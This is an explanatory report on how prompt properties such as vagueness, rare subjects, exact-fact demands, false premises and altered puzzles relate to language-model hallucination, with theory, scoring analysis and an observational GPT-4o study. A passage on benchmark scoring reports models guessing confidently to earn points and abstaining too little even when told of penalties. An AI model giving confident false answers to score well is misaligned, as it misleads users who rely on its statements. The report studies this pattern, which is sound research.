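# Which Prompts Make Language Models Hallucinate: Vague, Unusual, Factual, Adversarial and Stereotype-Twisted Inputs

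## What counts as a hallucination and how the rate is measured

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they produce replies to a user's text, called a prompt. The same model may answer one prompt correctly and describe a nonexistent book in reply to the next. Five properties of prompts are reputed to make hallucinations more frequent: vagueness, unusual subject matter, a demand for exact facts, adversarial wording, and a twist on a familiar text or stereotype. Two conditions in the training text might explain much of this pattern. The text may contain so little about a subject that the model has little to draw on, or it may repeat one answer so often that the model gives that answer even when the question calls for another.

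### How a model produces an answer

A model builds its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text. The pick usually involves chance, so the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. A model given identical instructions sometimes names the right variant of a protein (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (G12D).

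The probabilities come from training, which starts with pretraining. In this stage, developers have the model predict the next word across huge amounts of text and adjust its internal numbers to improve the predictions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that no statement in this text is labeled true or false. The model receives only examples of fluent language, and a sentence with the wrong birthday is as fluent as one with the right birthday.

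Developers then train the model further, typically on sample conversations and ratings of its replies, so that it answers questions helpfully instead of just continuing the text. This stage can also make the model more likely to decline a question, though less than one might hope. The reason, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, is that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

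### Hallucinations and other errors

In machine translation, "hallucination" meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then used it for any claim in a summary that the document did not support, including true ones. The sense of "false about the world" came later. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace this history in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* and give an example of why the definition matters. A passage in the prompt places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, the user asks where he lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true of the world but contradicts the passage, so whether it counts as a hallucination depends on which of the two it is checked against. Liu and colleagues conclude that a claim about hallucination means little unless it specifies the source used to judge what is true.

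Closed-book questions avoid most of this problem. The model must answer them from what it learned in training, without documents or search, so no supplied passage can conflict with the facts. Some false replies still belong in a different category.

A reasoning error is a wrong inference from correct information. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) counts logical errors as hallucinations, such as when a model answers 50 to 5 + 5 × 5. Farquhar and colleagues treat systematic failures of reasoning separately, which seems better for a question about training text, because an arithmetic mistake may have nothing to do with how much text the model saw on a subject. Altered puzzles are harder to classify. If a model gives the famous answer to a riddle whose wording has changed, the reply alone does not show whether the inference failed or the model repeated the old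 solution.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does not count outdated answers as hallucinations. It gives the example of a model whose training text ends in September 2023. When a user asks after the 2024 Paris Games where the latest Summer Olympics were held, the model answers Tokyo. The answer is false but consistent with the training text, so *HalluLens* classes it as a failure of factuality. The distinction doesn't help the user, but it helps researchers because the remedy for an outdated answer is newer text.

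*HalluLens* also covers falsehoods copied from a supplied document. Suppose a document says the 2024 Games were in Cape Town, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The faithful answer is "Cape Town". Under the paper's definition, "Paris" is a hallucination even though it is true, because it contradicts the source the user told the model to follow.

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" because a hallucination in psychiatry is a perception without a stimulus, and a language model perceives nothing. Confabulation means producing incorrect details without recognizing that they are incorrect. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" more narrowly, for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that fixes the model's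 random choices).

### One set of replies, several rates

*Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Gumaan, 2025) defines hallucination risk as the probability that a model's output contains a hallucination when the input comes from a given distribution of prompts. A hallucination rate therefore depends on the prompts as well as the model, and a harder set of prompts gives a higher rate for the same model.

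The hallucination rate also depends on how researchers count abstentions, which are replies that decline to answer, admit not knowing or ask for clarification. If a model gives 50 right answers, 30 wrong answers and 20 abstentions on a 100-question test, it has answered 30% of all the questions wrongly, but 37.5% of the 80 it attempted. The share of attempted answers that are wrong is called the selective risk. The share of questions attempted, here 80%, is called the coverage.

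Şenol (2026) relates the three measures in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*. If a model answers C questions correctly and W wrongly out of N, its coverage is (C + W)/N and its selective risk is W/(C + W). Their product is W/N, the share of all questions answered wrongly. In the example, coverage of 0.8 times selective risk of 0.375 gives 0.3.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) calculate the rate another way in *AA-Omniscience*, a closed-book test of 6,000 questions. They divide the number of wrong answers by the number of all replies that were not correct. This is meant to measure how often a model answers anyway when it does not know the answer. For the invented test, the rate is 30 out of 50, or 60%.

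The same set of replies can therefore give a "hallucination rate" of 30%, 37.5% or 60%, since all three calculations are in use under that name. The choice of calculation can even reverse a comparison between two kinds of prompt. Suppose someone rewords the 100 questions, and the model now gives 30 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 50 abstentions.

| Measure | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
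| Wrong answers among all prompts | 30% | 20% |
| Selective risk | 37.5% | 40% |
| Coverage | 80% | 50% |
| Wrong answers among replies that were not correct | 60% | 29% |

Whether the new wording reduced hallucination depends on the measure. Fewer users receive a false answer, but the answers users do receive are slightly more likely to be false, and 20 people who used to get a right answer no longer do. If a study reports only one of these rows, readers can't tell which of these changes occurred.

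Questions about invented subjects need a different rule because no correct description exists. If a researcher makes up a disease and asks what causes it, any substantive answer counts as a hallucination. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, a collection of more than 60,000 non-existent terms and names, therefore define the rate as the share of replies that are not abstentions. They do not count a reply that denies the thing exists as a hallucination. If all 100 questions in the first test had been about invented things, the model's 80 attempts would have given a rate of 80%. The rule makes grading simple, but the resulting figure should not be compared with a selective risk on real subjects, where an attempt has a chance of being right.

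Long replies are also harder to score because they contain many claims. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, an output is a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false. For long answers, Bang and colleagues instead split the text into separate claims and compute the share that Wikipedia supports. These approaches can give very different results. If a reply makes 20 independent claims and each has a 2% chance of being false, the chance of at least one false claim is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A prompt that draws out longer answers will therefore have a higher hallucination rate under Liu and colleagues' definition, even if each claim is just as reliable.

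Another language model now usually grades the replies using written criteria, but some cases are still borderline. For example, *AA-Omniscience* includes a question about the heating value of coal coke, to be answered to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, and the grading scheme treats "25" as partially correct. A two-way scheme would have to count that reply as either correct or incorrect.

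### Five properties of prompts

Surveys already list features of the prompt among the causes of hallucination. Alansari and Luqman mention unclear prompts, and Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, lists adversarial input and a tendency to confirm what the user has said. These everyday labels need more precise definitions before anyone can test them.

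A vague, or underspecified, prompt leaves out information needed to determine a single correct answer. Jackson and colleagues give an example from their own drafts: "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" Many cases did, so the question lacks a definite referent, the particular person, thing or event it is about.

An unusual prompt is about a rare entity, meaning a person, thing or term that occurs only a few times in the training text. An example is a request to describe the work of a minor Estonian botanist. A topic that is exotic to most people but fills thousands of web pages does not count as rare.

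In this report, a factual prompt is one whose answer is an exact item, such as a date, number, name or reference. OpenAI uses the birthday of one of its researchers and the title of his doctoral dissertation as examples. A question about his general field of research would have far more acceptable answers.

Adversarial wording pushes a model towards a false answer, whether or not the user intends it. It usually contains a false premise, as in "Why did Einstein receive his second Nobel Prize?", when he received only one. Pressure from the user also counts, such as insisting that a correct answer is wrong.

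"Stereotype-twisted" covers two different kinds of prompt. One is a well-known puzzle with a changed detail, such as "Which is heavier, a kilogram of steel or two kilograms of feathers?" The familiar version has a kilogram of each, so its answer, that they weigh the same, is wrong here. The other kind touches a social stereotype. In "The nurse rang the engineer because she had not finished the bridge drawings", the drawings suggest that "she" is the engineer, while a stereotype about the two jobs suggests the nurse. Both kinds are altered familiar questions, which read like a well-known text or fit a stereotype but contain a detail that changes the answer. The model has to overcome a more or less fixed wording in a puzzle, which the training text may repeat many times, whereas a stereotype is a loose association spread over many unrelated sentences.

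The properties often overlap in a single short question. "What is the usual adult dose of Clutterine?" has an unusual subject, since Clutterine is one of the invented drug names in *PhantomBench*. It also presupposes that the drug exists, and answering it requires a number. If a model supplies a dose, it is unclear which property was responsible. Jung and Gonen partly address this by asking about the same invented name in different ways. "Is there anything called X?" leaves open whether X exists, while "When was X first introduced?" presupposes that it does. The name is equally unfamiliar in both, but answering the second question also requires a date.

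### What each kind of evidence can show

A theoretical argument starts from assumptions about training and derives what errors must follow. It can explain why rare facts should cause errors at all, and it covers models that nobody has built yet. It can't predict how large the effect will be in a commercial chatbot or account for any property that the assumptions leave out.

Observational studies use existing prompts, from question collections or records of use, and compare how often the model errs on prompts with and without some feature. These prompts are realistic, but their features tend to be correlated. If people tend to be vague about obscure subjects, for example, errors caused by the obscurity will appear to come from the vagueness. Statistical adjustment helps only with features that the researchers recorded.

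Such studies often report an odds ratio, which is the odds of an outcome when a feature is present divided by the odds when it is absent. Suppose a model gives false answers to 40 of 100 vague prompts and to 25 of 100 specific ones. The odds of a false answer are 40 to 60, or 0.67, in the vague group and 25 to 75, or 0.33, in the specific group, so the odds ratio is 2. A value of 1 would mean no difference, and a value below 1 would mean fewer false answers among the vague prompts. False answers are 1.6 times as common in the vague group, not twice as common, because the odds ratio compares odds rather than rates. The gap between the two ratios widens as errors become more frequent. If the counts were 90 and 80, the odds ratio would be 2.25, but false answers would be only 1.125 times as common.

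The most direct way to find out whether a property of a prompt raises the hallucination rate is an experiment in which researchers change that property, hold the rest constant and compare the replies. This works only if the edit changes nothing else, which is hard to ensure. Jackson and colleagues repaired their vague legal question by asking for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The new version has a single answer, but that answer is a recent judgment that may appear very little in the training text. Comparing the two versions would therefore measure the effect of rarity as well as vagueness.

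Researchers can measure what happens inside a model by examining the numbers it computes between prompt and reply. These measurements can help them distinguish between explanations for the same wrong answer. For example, the model may have no trace of the right answer, or a stronger association may override it. A pattern that accompanies false answers may not cause them, so the more convincing studies also alter the internal numbers and check whether the reply changes. Companies rarely give outsiders access to the internals of their leading systems, so much of this work uses smaller, openly available models.

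## Theory: why too little or too much training text leads to false answers

A language model that has learned to compare numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 even if it never saw that pair in training, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from a rule. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call facts like the comparison systematic, because they follow from a rule, and facts like the birthday arbitrary. One of their examples of an arbitrary fact is that a certain woman had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses the year *The Shining* came out, 1977, which a model can learn only by seeing it repeatedly.

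Kalai and Vempala's argument covers only arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch. Pretraining aims to predict text, and new text will describe lunches that do not appear in the training data. To predict well, a model must therefore give some probability to statements absent from that data. But most of the unseen statements it could produce are untrue, so if it writes a sentence about such a lunch, with a name, a restaurant and a day, the sentence is almost certainly false.

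### Estimating the unseen facts

The size of the problem depends on how many facts the training text leaves out. Kalai and Vempala estimate this with a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and that originated with Alan Turing. They use the share of the training text made up of singletons, which are facts that occur exactly once, to estimate the probability that the next fact will be one the text does not contain.

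Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions concern a person whose birthday is mentioned only once. Removing one mention at random then has exactly a 20% chance of removing a person's birthday from the text entirely, because this happens only if the mention is one of those 200. A new mention relates to the training text much as the removed mention relates to the other 999, so about 20% of new mentions should concern birthdays missing from the training text. With n mentions, the error in this estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

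The singletons matter because they indicate how often people will mention birthdays that are missing from the training text. They are not themselves the errors, since a model may well reproduce a birthday that appeared there only once.

### The singleton bound

In Kalai and Vempala's sense, a model is calibrated if the statements to which it gives a certain probability appear in real text with that probability on average. In the example, 20% of new birthday statements concern unseen birthdays, so about 20% of a calibrated model's birthday statements must too. The model cannot distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that 20% will be false. A model that only repeated its training text would avoid these errors, but it would be badly calibrated because it would give zero probability to 20% of new birthday statements.

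Kalai and Vempala turn this reasoning into an inequality that holds for at least 99% of possible training sets of n documents:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ false statements) − 7/√n

The proof needs several assumptions:

- The training documents are independent samples from a world that does not change.
- Each document contains at most one arbitrary fact, and every stated fact is true.
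- False statements vastly outnumber true ones.
- The training text gives no hint that some unseen statements are likelier to be true, or to be common, than others.
- The model writes without a prompt, and abstentions play no part.

This version of the inequality works poorly for birthdays. Each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, which more than cancels a singleton share of 0.2. The inequality works better for cases such as article references, where the number of possible false answers is almost unlimited.

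Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a bound that does suit birthdays and allows for prompts and abstentions. They assume that users' questions come from the same distribution as the questions in training. Each question has one correct answer, which chance picks from a set of equally likely candidates, independently of every other question. There is only one way to write the answer, and the training text gives either that answer or an abstention. Under these assumptions, with 99% probability,

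error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the share of training examples that are singletons, excluding abstentions. E is the number of wrong answers to a question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration.

If the singleton share is 20%, there are 364 wrong dates, and a model trained on a billion examples has no miscalibration, the minimum error rate is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0050, or about 18.9%. With only a million examples, the last term grows to 0.118 and the minimum falls to 7.7%. Kalai and colleagues leave out the subtracted terms when they summarize the result as a 20% singleton share meaning at least 20% errors. They also show that the bound can't be much higher, because some calibrated models err at about this rate by guessing at random about the unseen fifth and being right once in 365 times.

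If a model replied "I don't know" to every question about an unseen birthday, the last term, δ, would be about 0.2 and the minimum would disappear. The bound therefore limits models that imitate text faithfully, and a model can avoid it by abstaining more often than abstentions occur in the text.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models simple enough to control. They took film facts from IMDb (actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year) and varied how often each fact was repeated, so that the singleton share ranged from 0% to 100%. They trained bigram models, which pick each item by looking only at the one before it, on 10,000 examples each. As the singleton share increased, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. Because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose,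 a hallucination rate below the singleton share does not contradict the theory. The exact relationship varied so much between models that Miao and Kearns treat the inequality as a guide rather than testing it strictly.

They found the same upward trend in larger models they trained further on short biographies. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut hallucination by up to 40%, because it made the models overconfident about the repeated facts and left less probability for invented ones. The results support the theory, although the two reviewers listed on the paper appear, from their initials and employers, to be Kalai and Vempala themselves.

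### From generating text to judging it

Many hallucinations have nothing to do with singletons. To cover more of them, Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with a task that learning theorists understand well, sorting valid statements from invalid ones. They use the language model as the judge. Half of the judge's test consists of valid statements from the training distribution, and half consists of errors picked at random. If there are E possible errors, the judge accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and otherwise rejects it. With V valid statements, they prove that

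error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

The judge can mistakenly accept a falsehood or reject a true statement. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the judge accepts it only if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, so the model produces an accepted falsehood more than twice as often as it appears in the test. The judge rejects a true statement when the model gives it a low probability. If such statements make up 10% of the training text, about 10% of a calibrated model's output must also be improbable statements. Few of those are true, so nearly all of that 10% is false. The rejected true statements make up only 5% of the test, because half of the test consists of errors, so these falsehoods are again about twice as frequent in the output as the judge's mistakes are in the test.

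For an unseen birthday, a model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is below 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. It is wrong only about the true dates, which makes its error rate 50%. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. Random guessing is also wrong 99.7% of the time (364 times in 365).

Unlike the singleton bound, this result applies whatever makes the judging hard. Another cause is a model badly suited to the task. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of", so it can't choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind". Kalai and colleagues show that it must be wrong at least half the time across the two sentences. Both phrases are common, so more training text would not help.

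Kalai and colleagues use a similar explanation for invented references, which the singleton bound doesn't predict. Published works tend to appear many times, on authors' web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists, so few should be singletons. Yet models have been known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. This is plausible, but the theory doesn't predict that titles should be harder to store than, say, capital cities.

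### Why later training need not remove the errors

Both bounds concern pretrained models. OpenAI's 2025 preprint points out that a developer could avoid hallucinations entirely by building a system that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Later training moves models away from calibration. Before reinforcement learning, a stage that rewards preferred replies, GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions, but they matched less well afterwards.

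Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining problem to scoring. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model is 10% confident, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever there is any chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the same guess earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3, or −2.6 points on average. With a penalty of L points, guessing scores better than abstaining only when confidence exceeds L/(1 + L).

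| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Average score of a guess at 10% confidence | Average score of a guess at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | above 50% | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | above 75% | −2.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | above 90% | −8.0 | −1.0 |

Nine of the ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4, while an answer with factual errors might earn 5 or 6.

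They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first asked each question alone, then added an instruction that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
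| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When neither model has the extra instruction, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. With the subject matter unchanged, adding the one-sentence instruction raised GPT-5-mini's share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9 points, nearly quadrupling the latter. The extra attempts were therefore right only about 9% of the time, close to the 10% guess in the calculation above.

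Kalai and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, for example from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the method. When the prompt stated a penalty for wrong answers, the method improved every model's score. The models also abstained more as the stated penalty rose, though not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the method, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

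These results show that common tests reward guessing and that models respond to stated stakes, but not that the tests caused the guessing. Kalai and colleagues did not train two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules, which would test this directly.

### When the usual answer is too common

If the training text repeats every fact of some type, the singleton share is zero and the bound sets no minimum hallucination rate. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about such facts. However, a model may still answer falsely if the question only resembles one that the training text repeats.

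To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the usual version of a puzzle is 1,000 times as common in the training text as an altered version. Before the model takes the changed word into account, the odds favour the usual answer 1,000 to 1. Suppose also that the model treats the changed word as 50 times as likely to occur in the altered puzzle as in the usual one. Dividing 1,000 by 50 leaves odds of 20 to 1 for the usual answer, or a probability of about 95%. A model that draws its answers at random from these probabilities will be right about once in 21 attempts, and one that always picks the most likely answer will never be right.

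A careful human reader would give the changed word much more weight than 50 to 1, because "two kilograms of feathers" hardly ever appears in the usual puzzle about steel and feathers. The error therefore requires both a very common original and a model that gives too little weight to the change. If the model weighed the word at 5,000 to 1, the right answer would lead 5 to 1 with the same training text. Better reading of the prompt could fix this kind of error, but it can't supply a birthday that never appeared in the training text.

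None of the theorems above covers this case directly. The OpenAI preprint mentions it only briefly, under distribution shift, where the questions in use differ from the training text. Its example is a question about whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which it says may be unlikely in the training data. That riddle is old, so a version with unequal weights would illustrate the problem better.

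The two conditions should also produce different patterns of error. In the same preprint, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday, even though it was told to answer only if it knew the date. An overwhelming association should instead produce the same wrong answer nearly every time. If so, asking twice and comparing the answers would catch many invented birthdays but few wrong answers to altered puzzles.

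### What the theory implies for the five properties

The theory most clearly predicts that a calibrated model makes more errors the more often users ask about unusual subjects whose facts are missing from the training text. Kalai and Vempala extend their bound to several types of fact, each with its own singleton share, so the theory can predict more false answers about people's lunches than about country capitals. It can't predict whether a model will correctly answer a particular question about a minor botanist, because the bound describes an average over many questions.

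Requests for exact facts should also cause more errors, because an exact answer has more wrong alternatives. Suppose a fifth of the questions are about birthdays the model never saw in training, and it guesses at random on those. If users ask for the day, wrong guesses will make up about 19.9% of all answers. If they ask for the month, the figure is 18.3%, and for the season, 15%. If they suggest a date and ask whether it is right, with both answers equally likely, the figure is 10%. The difference between a day and a month is small, so precision alone should matter less than whether the model has seen the fact.

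The theory does not clearly cover vague prompts, because the singleton bound assumes one correct answer per question. A vague prompt might have several acceptable answers, which would make an error less likely, or the user might have one meaning in mind that the model must guess. Right-or-nothing scoring would then discourage the model from asking what the user meant, because a request for clarification earns no points. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" without any context. One gave a statistical term, another an investment fund and the third a group-buying scheme. All three were wrong, and none asked where the user had seen the abbreviation. But the abbreviation is both rare and ambiguous, so the example does not show which property caused the errors.

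Kalai and Vempala give the prompt "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named" as an example of adversarial wording. Any list of names would be false, so the only good continuation is a retraction, but ordinary text rarely starts a sentence that way and then admits that the elves don't exist. The validity-judgement argument can handle such a prompt by counting only abstentions and corrections as valid. It applies less well to prompts chosen because they mislead the model, since it assumes that questions in use resemble those in training. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when that assumption fails, but they do not prove it. The theory also doesn't cover a user who keeps insisting that a correct answer is wrong.

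The singleton bound makes no prediction about altered familiar questions, but the odds calculation predicts more errors when the original is more famous and the change is harder to notice. A social stereotype should have a weaker effect than a famous puzzle if its associations in the training text are less lopsided. If the training text favored the stereotyped answer by 30 to 1 instead of 1,000 to 1, the same 50-to-1 clue would be enough to give the right answer.

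### Objections and replies

Kalai and Vempala argue that even a training set covering much of the web can contain many facts only once, because developers deliberately remove duplicates and because in many kinds of data the share of items seen only once stays about the same as the collection grows. The minutes of a town meeting, for instance, may record facts that nobody repeats. This makes a sizeable singleton share plausible for some types of fact, but it doesn't give a figure for any real model.

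*Innovation* (2026) identifies a more technical problem with the assumptions about unseen facts. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true but some are expected to be more common than others, the error term grows with the size of the training set until the bound becomes vacuous. For the bound to remain informative with a billion documents, false statements would have to outnumber true ones by far more than a billion to one. That may hold for invented references, but certainly not for birthdays. Kalai and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that every candidate answer is equally likely. This is nearly true of birthdays but not of birthplaces, because a model that guesses the nearest large city will often be right.

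Kalai and Vempala concede that such patterns can reduce errors. They give the example that a model could learn to predict the meals of people who eat the same lunch every day. They also accept that documents containing several facts might lower the minimum rate.

Gumaan summarises a stronger result, a proof that no computable model can reproduce every computable function that gives the true answers, so a sufficiently general model must fail on some questions. OpenAI replies that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The two claims are compatible, because the proof shows that a model will sometimes lack the right answer, and the model hallucinates only if it answers anyway. The OpenAI preprint also cites work showing that abstention has a drawback, because a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or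 fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

Search tools also change the problem, because a birthday missing from the training text may be easy to find online. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for a model to contradict a document in its prompt, since it could check its answer against the document. The singleton share of the training text is therefore a poor predictor of the error rate of a chatbot that searches before it answers. Search does not remove the scoring problem, because some questions have no answer to find, and a model still gains nothing by saying so under right-or-nothing scoring.

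## Observational studies: large question sets and records of use

"What division is the Canadian Army Doctrine of?" is vague because "division" has several meanings and the question doesn't show which one applies. It is one of 369,837 questions that Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) used in *What Makes a Good Query?* to find out which features of a question are associated with false answers. The study is observational because they labelled the questions' features but did not add or remove any.

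The questions they call "real-world" come from 13 question-answering datasets that researchers use to test models, not from records of chatbot use. MathQA, for example, consists of math word problems. The questions appear in three formats. Extractive prompts include a passage that contains the answer, multiple-choice prompts include a list of options, and abstractive prompts include neither, so they are closed-book questions. Three of the datasets appear in two formats, so some questions probably count twice.

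### How the study labelled and graded the questions

The study tested the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and used the same model to label the features of each question. For each feature, the model received a definition and five examples, then classified the question as having the feature or not. For instance, a question lacked specificity if it left out a time, place or entity needed to settle its meaning, or if it had several plausible readings.

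The count is 17 features in the preprint's abstract, while Watson and colleagues give 22 in the published abstract. Both can be right, since the study has 17 yes-or-no features, four numerical measures such as length, and the task format.

GPT-4o may have memorised some test questions, so Watson and colleagues graded it on paraphrases. For each question, they kept six paraphrases that stayed close to its meaning and collected GPT-4o's answer to each paraphrase. A language model then judged each answer against the reference answer. They labelled a question "safe" if none of the six answers was wrong, "borderline" if one to three were wrong, and "risky" if four to six were wrong.

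The grading formula also includes two measures of how closely the answer's wording matches the reference. The judge's yes-or-no verdict has a weight of 0.6, the other two measures have weights of 0.3 and 0.1, and the cut-off is 0.5. The wording measures can add at most 0.4, which cannot overturn the verdict, so the results depend entirely on the judge.

The judge could mark an answer only as correct or incorrect. Abstentions and arithmetic errors would presumably both count as incorrect, so the study measures wrong answers in general, not just hallucinations. This matters most for vague questions. If GPT-4o had asked which sense of "division" the user meant, its reply would have counted as incorrect.

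The format made a large difference to the results:

| Format | Safe | Borderline | Risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive (passage supplied) | 69.0% | 23.0% | 8.0% |
| Multiple choice | 47.0% | 29.9% | 23.1% |
| Abstractive (closed-book) | 33.4% | 22.0% | 44.5% |

### What the odds ratios mean

Watson and colleagues used ordinal regression, a method for outcomes that fall into ranked classes. It estimates how much a feature multiplies the odds that a question falls into a riskier class, with the other features held constant. It assumes this multiplier is the same at the boundary between safe and borderline as at the boundary between borderline and risky.

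The last column below converts each odds ratio into the percentage of questions that would be risky with the feature if 30% would be risky without it.

| Feature | Questions with it | Odds ratio | Risky share, if otherwise 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | 18% | 2.38 | 51% |
| Clause complexity | 16% | 1.76 | 43% |
| Negation | 4% | 1.36 | 37% |
| Rare words | 11% | 1.10 | 32% |
| Presupposition | 87% | 1.06 | 31% |
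| Answerability | 93% | 0.33 | 12% |

Of the features that raise risk, lack of specificity has the largest odds ratio. The small odds ratios for rare words and presupposition are easy to misread. Nearly nine in ten questions contain a presupposition, because almost any question assumes something. For example, "Central America's Panama seceded from which country in 1903?" assumes that Panama seceded from a country that year, which is true. The odds ratio of 1.06 for presupposition is therefore almost no evidence about the effect of false premises.

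Rare words are also different from rare entities. A question about the trapezium bone contains a rare word, but the bone is covered in anatomy textbooks, while a question about an obscure botanist may use only common words. The study did not measure how often a question's subject appears in the training text. The closest substitutes it measured had almost no effect, with an odds ratio of 1.01 for containing a name and 1.00 for belonging to a specialised field.

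Answerability has the strongest association with hallucination, and its measured effect may include some of the effect of obscurity. A question counts as answerable if it has a verifiable answer in the supplied context or in widely known facts. The label therefore depends partly on whether the prompt included a passage and partly on how well known the fact is.

GPT-4o may also have been more likely to label a question answerable when it could answer it correctly. It labelled "Beyoncé would take a break from music in which year?" unanswerable, although the question simply asks for a date. Watson and colleagues expect labelling mistakes to weaken the measured effects rather than reverse them. That is reasonable if the mistakes are random, but if gaps in GPT-4o's knowledge caused both the wrong label and the wrong answer, the mistakes would make the association between unanswerable questions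 and wrong answers look stronger.

### Why longer prompts look safer

Clause complexity raises the odds of a riskier class, while a higher clause count lowers them (odds ratio 0.77), as does greater length (0.81). These results don't necessarily conflict, because the features were measured differently. GPT-4o judged whether a question had several subordinate clauses, while software counted clauses and measured length. The length includes any passage supplied with the question, and the clause count probably does too, because it closely tracks length.

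Extractive prompts are therefore both the longest and the safest, and the regression that produced these odds ratios does not adjust for format. If short closed-book questions were risky 40% of the time, long closed-book questions 50%, and much longer prompts that include a passage 8%, length would raise risk among closed-book questions even though the longest prompts overall were the safest.

The results within each format fit this explanation. Risk rises with length for closed-book questions, stays low at all lengths for extractive ones, and is in between for multiple choice. Watson and colleagues suggest that richer sentence structure may give the model helpful context. A passage containing the answer does help, but these figures don't show that adding clauses to a question would.

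Format could also distort the result for vagueness. Another of the paper's examples, "Where did this pattern come from?", makes sense only with a passage about a particular pattern.

### Which effects survive adjustment

To deal with such problems, Watson and colleagues estimated the probability that each question had a given feature, based on its other features, its dataset and its format. They then compared questions with similar estimated probabilities, once by weighting them and once by sorting them into ten groups. The comparison works only if there are enough similar questions both with and without the feature. They measured this by the share of questions whose estimated probability was between 5% and 95%.

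| Feature | Comparable questions | Change in risky share, by weighting | Change in risky share, by grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | 81% | +21.2 points | +19.9 points |
| Clause complexity | 97% | +10.3 points | +8.3 points |
| Words such as "he" or "that" with no clear reference | 92% | +5.9 points | +7.1 points |
| Presupposition | 84% | +1.6 points | +0.7 points |
| Rare words | 94% | +1.5 points | +0.9 points |
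| Negation | 34% | not reported | not reported |
| Answerability | 34% | not reported | not reported |

A vague question was thus about 20 percentage points more likely to be risky than a similar specific one. This is the study's best evidence about vagueness, because it adjusts for format. However, the method allows the outcome to be either the observed class or the regression's own prediction, and the paper does not specify which produced the table. If it was the prediction, the adjusted figures partly repeat the regression. The study also did not measure how obscure each question's subject was, so it could not adjust for obscurity, which may explain some of the 20 points.

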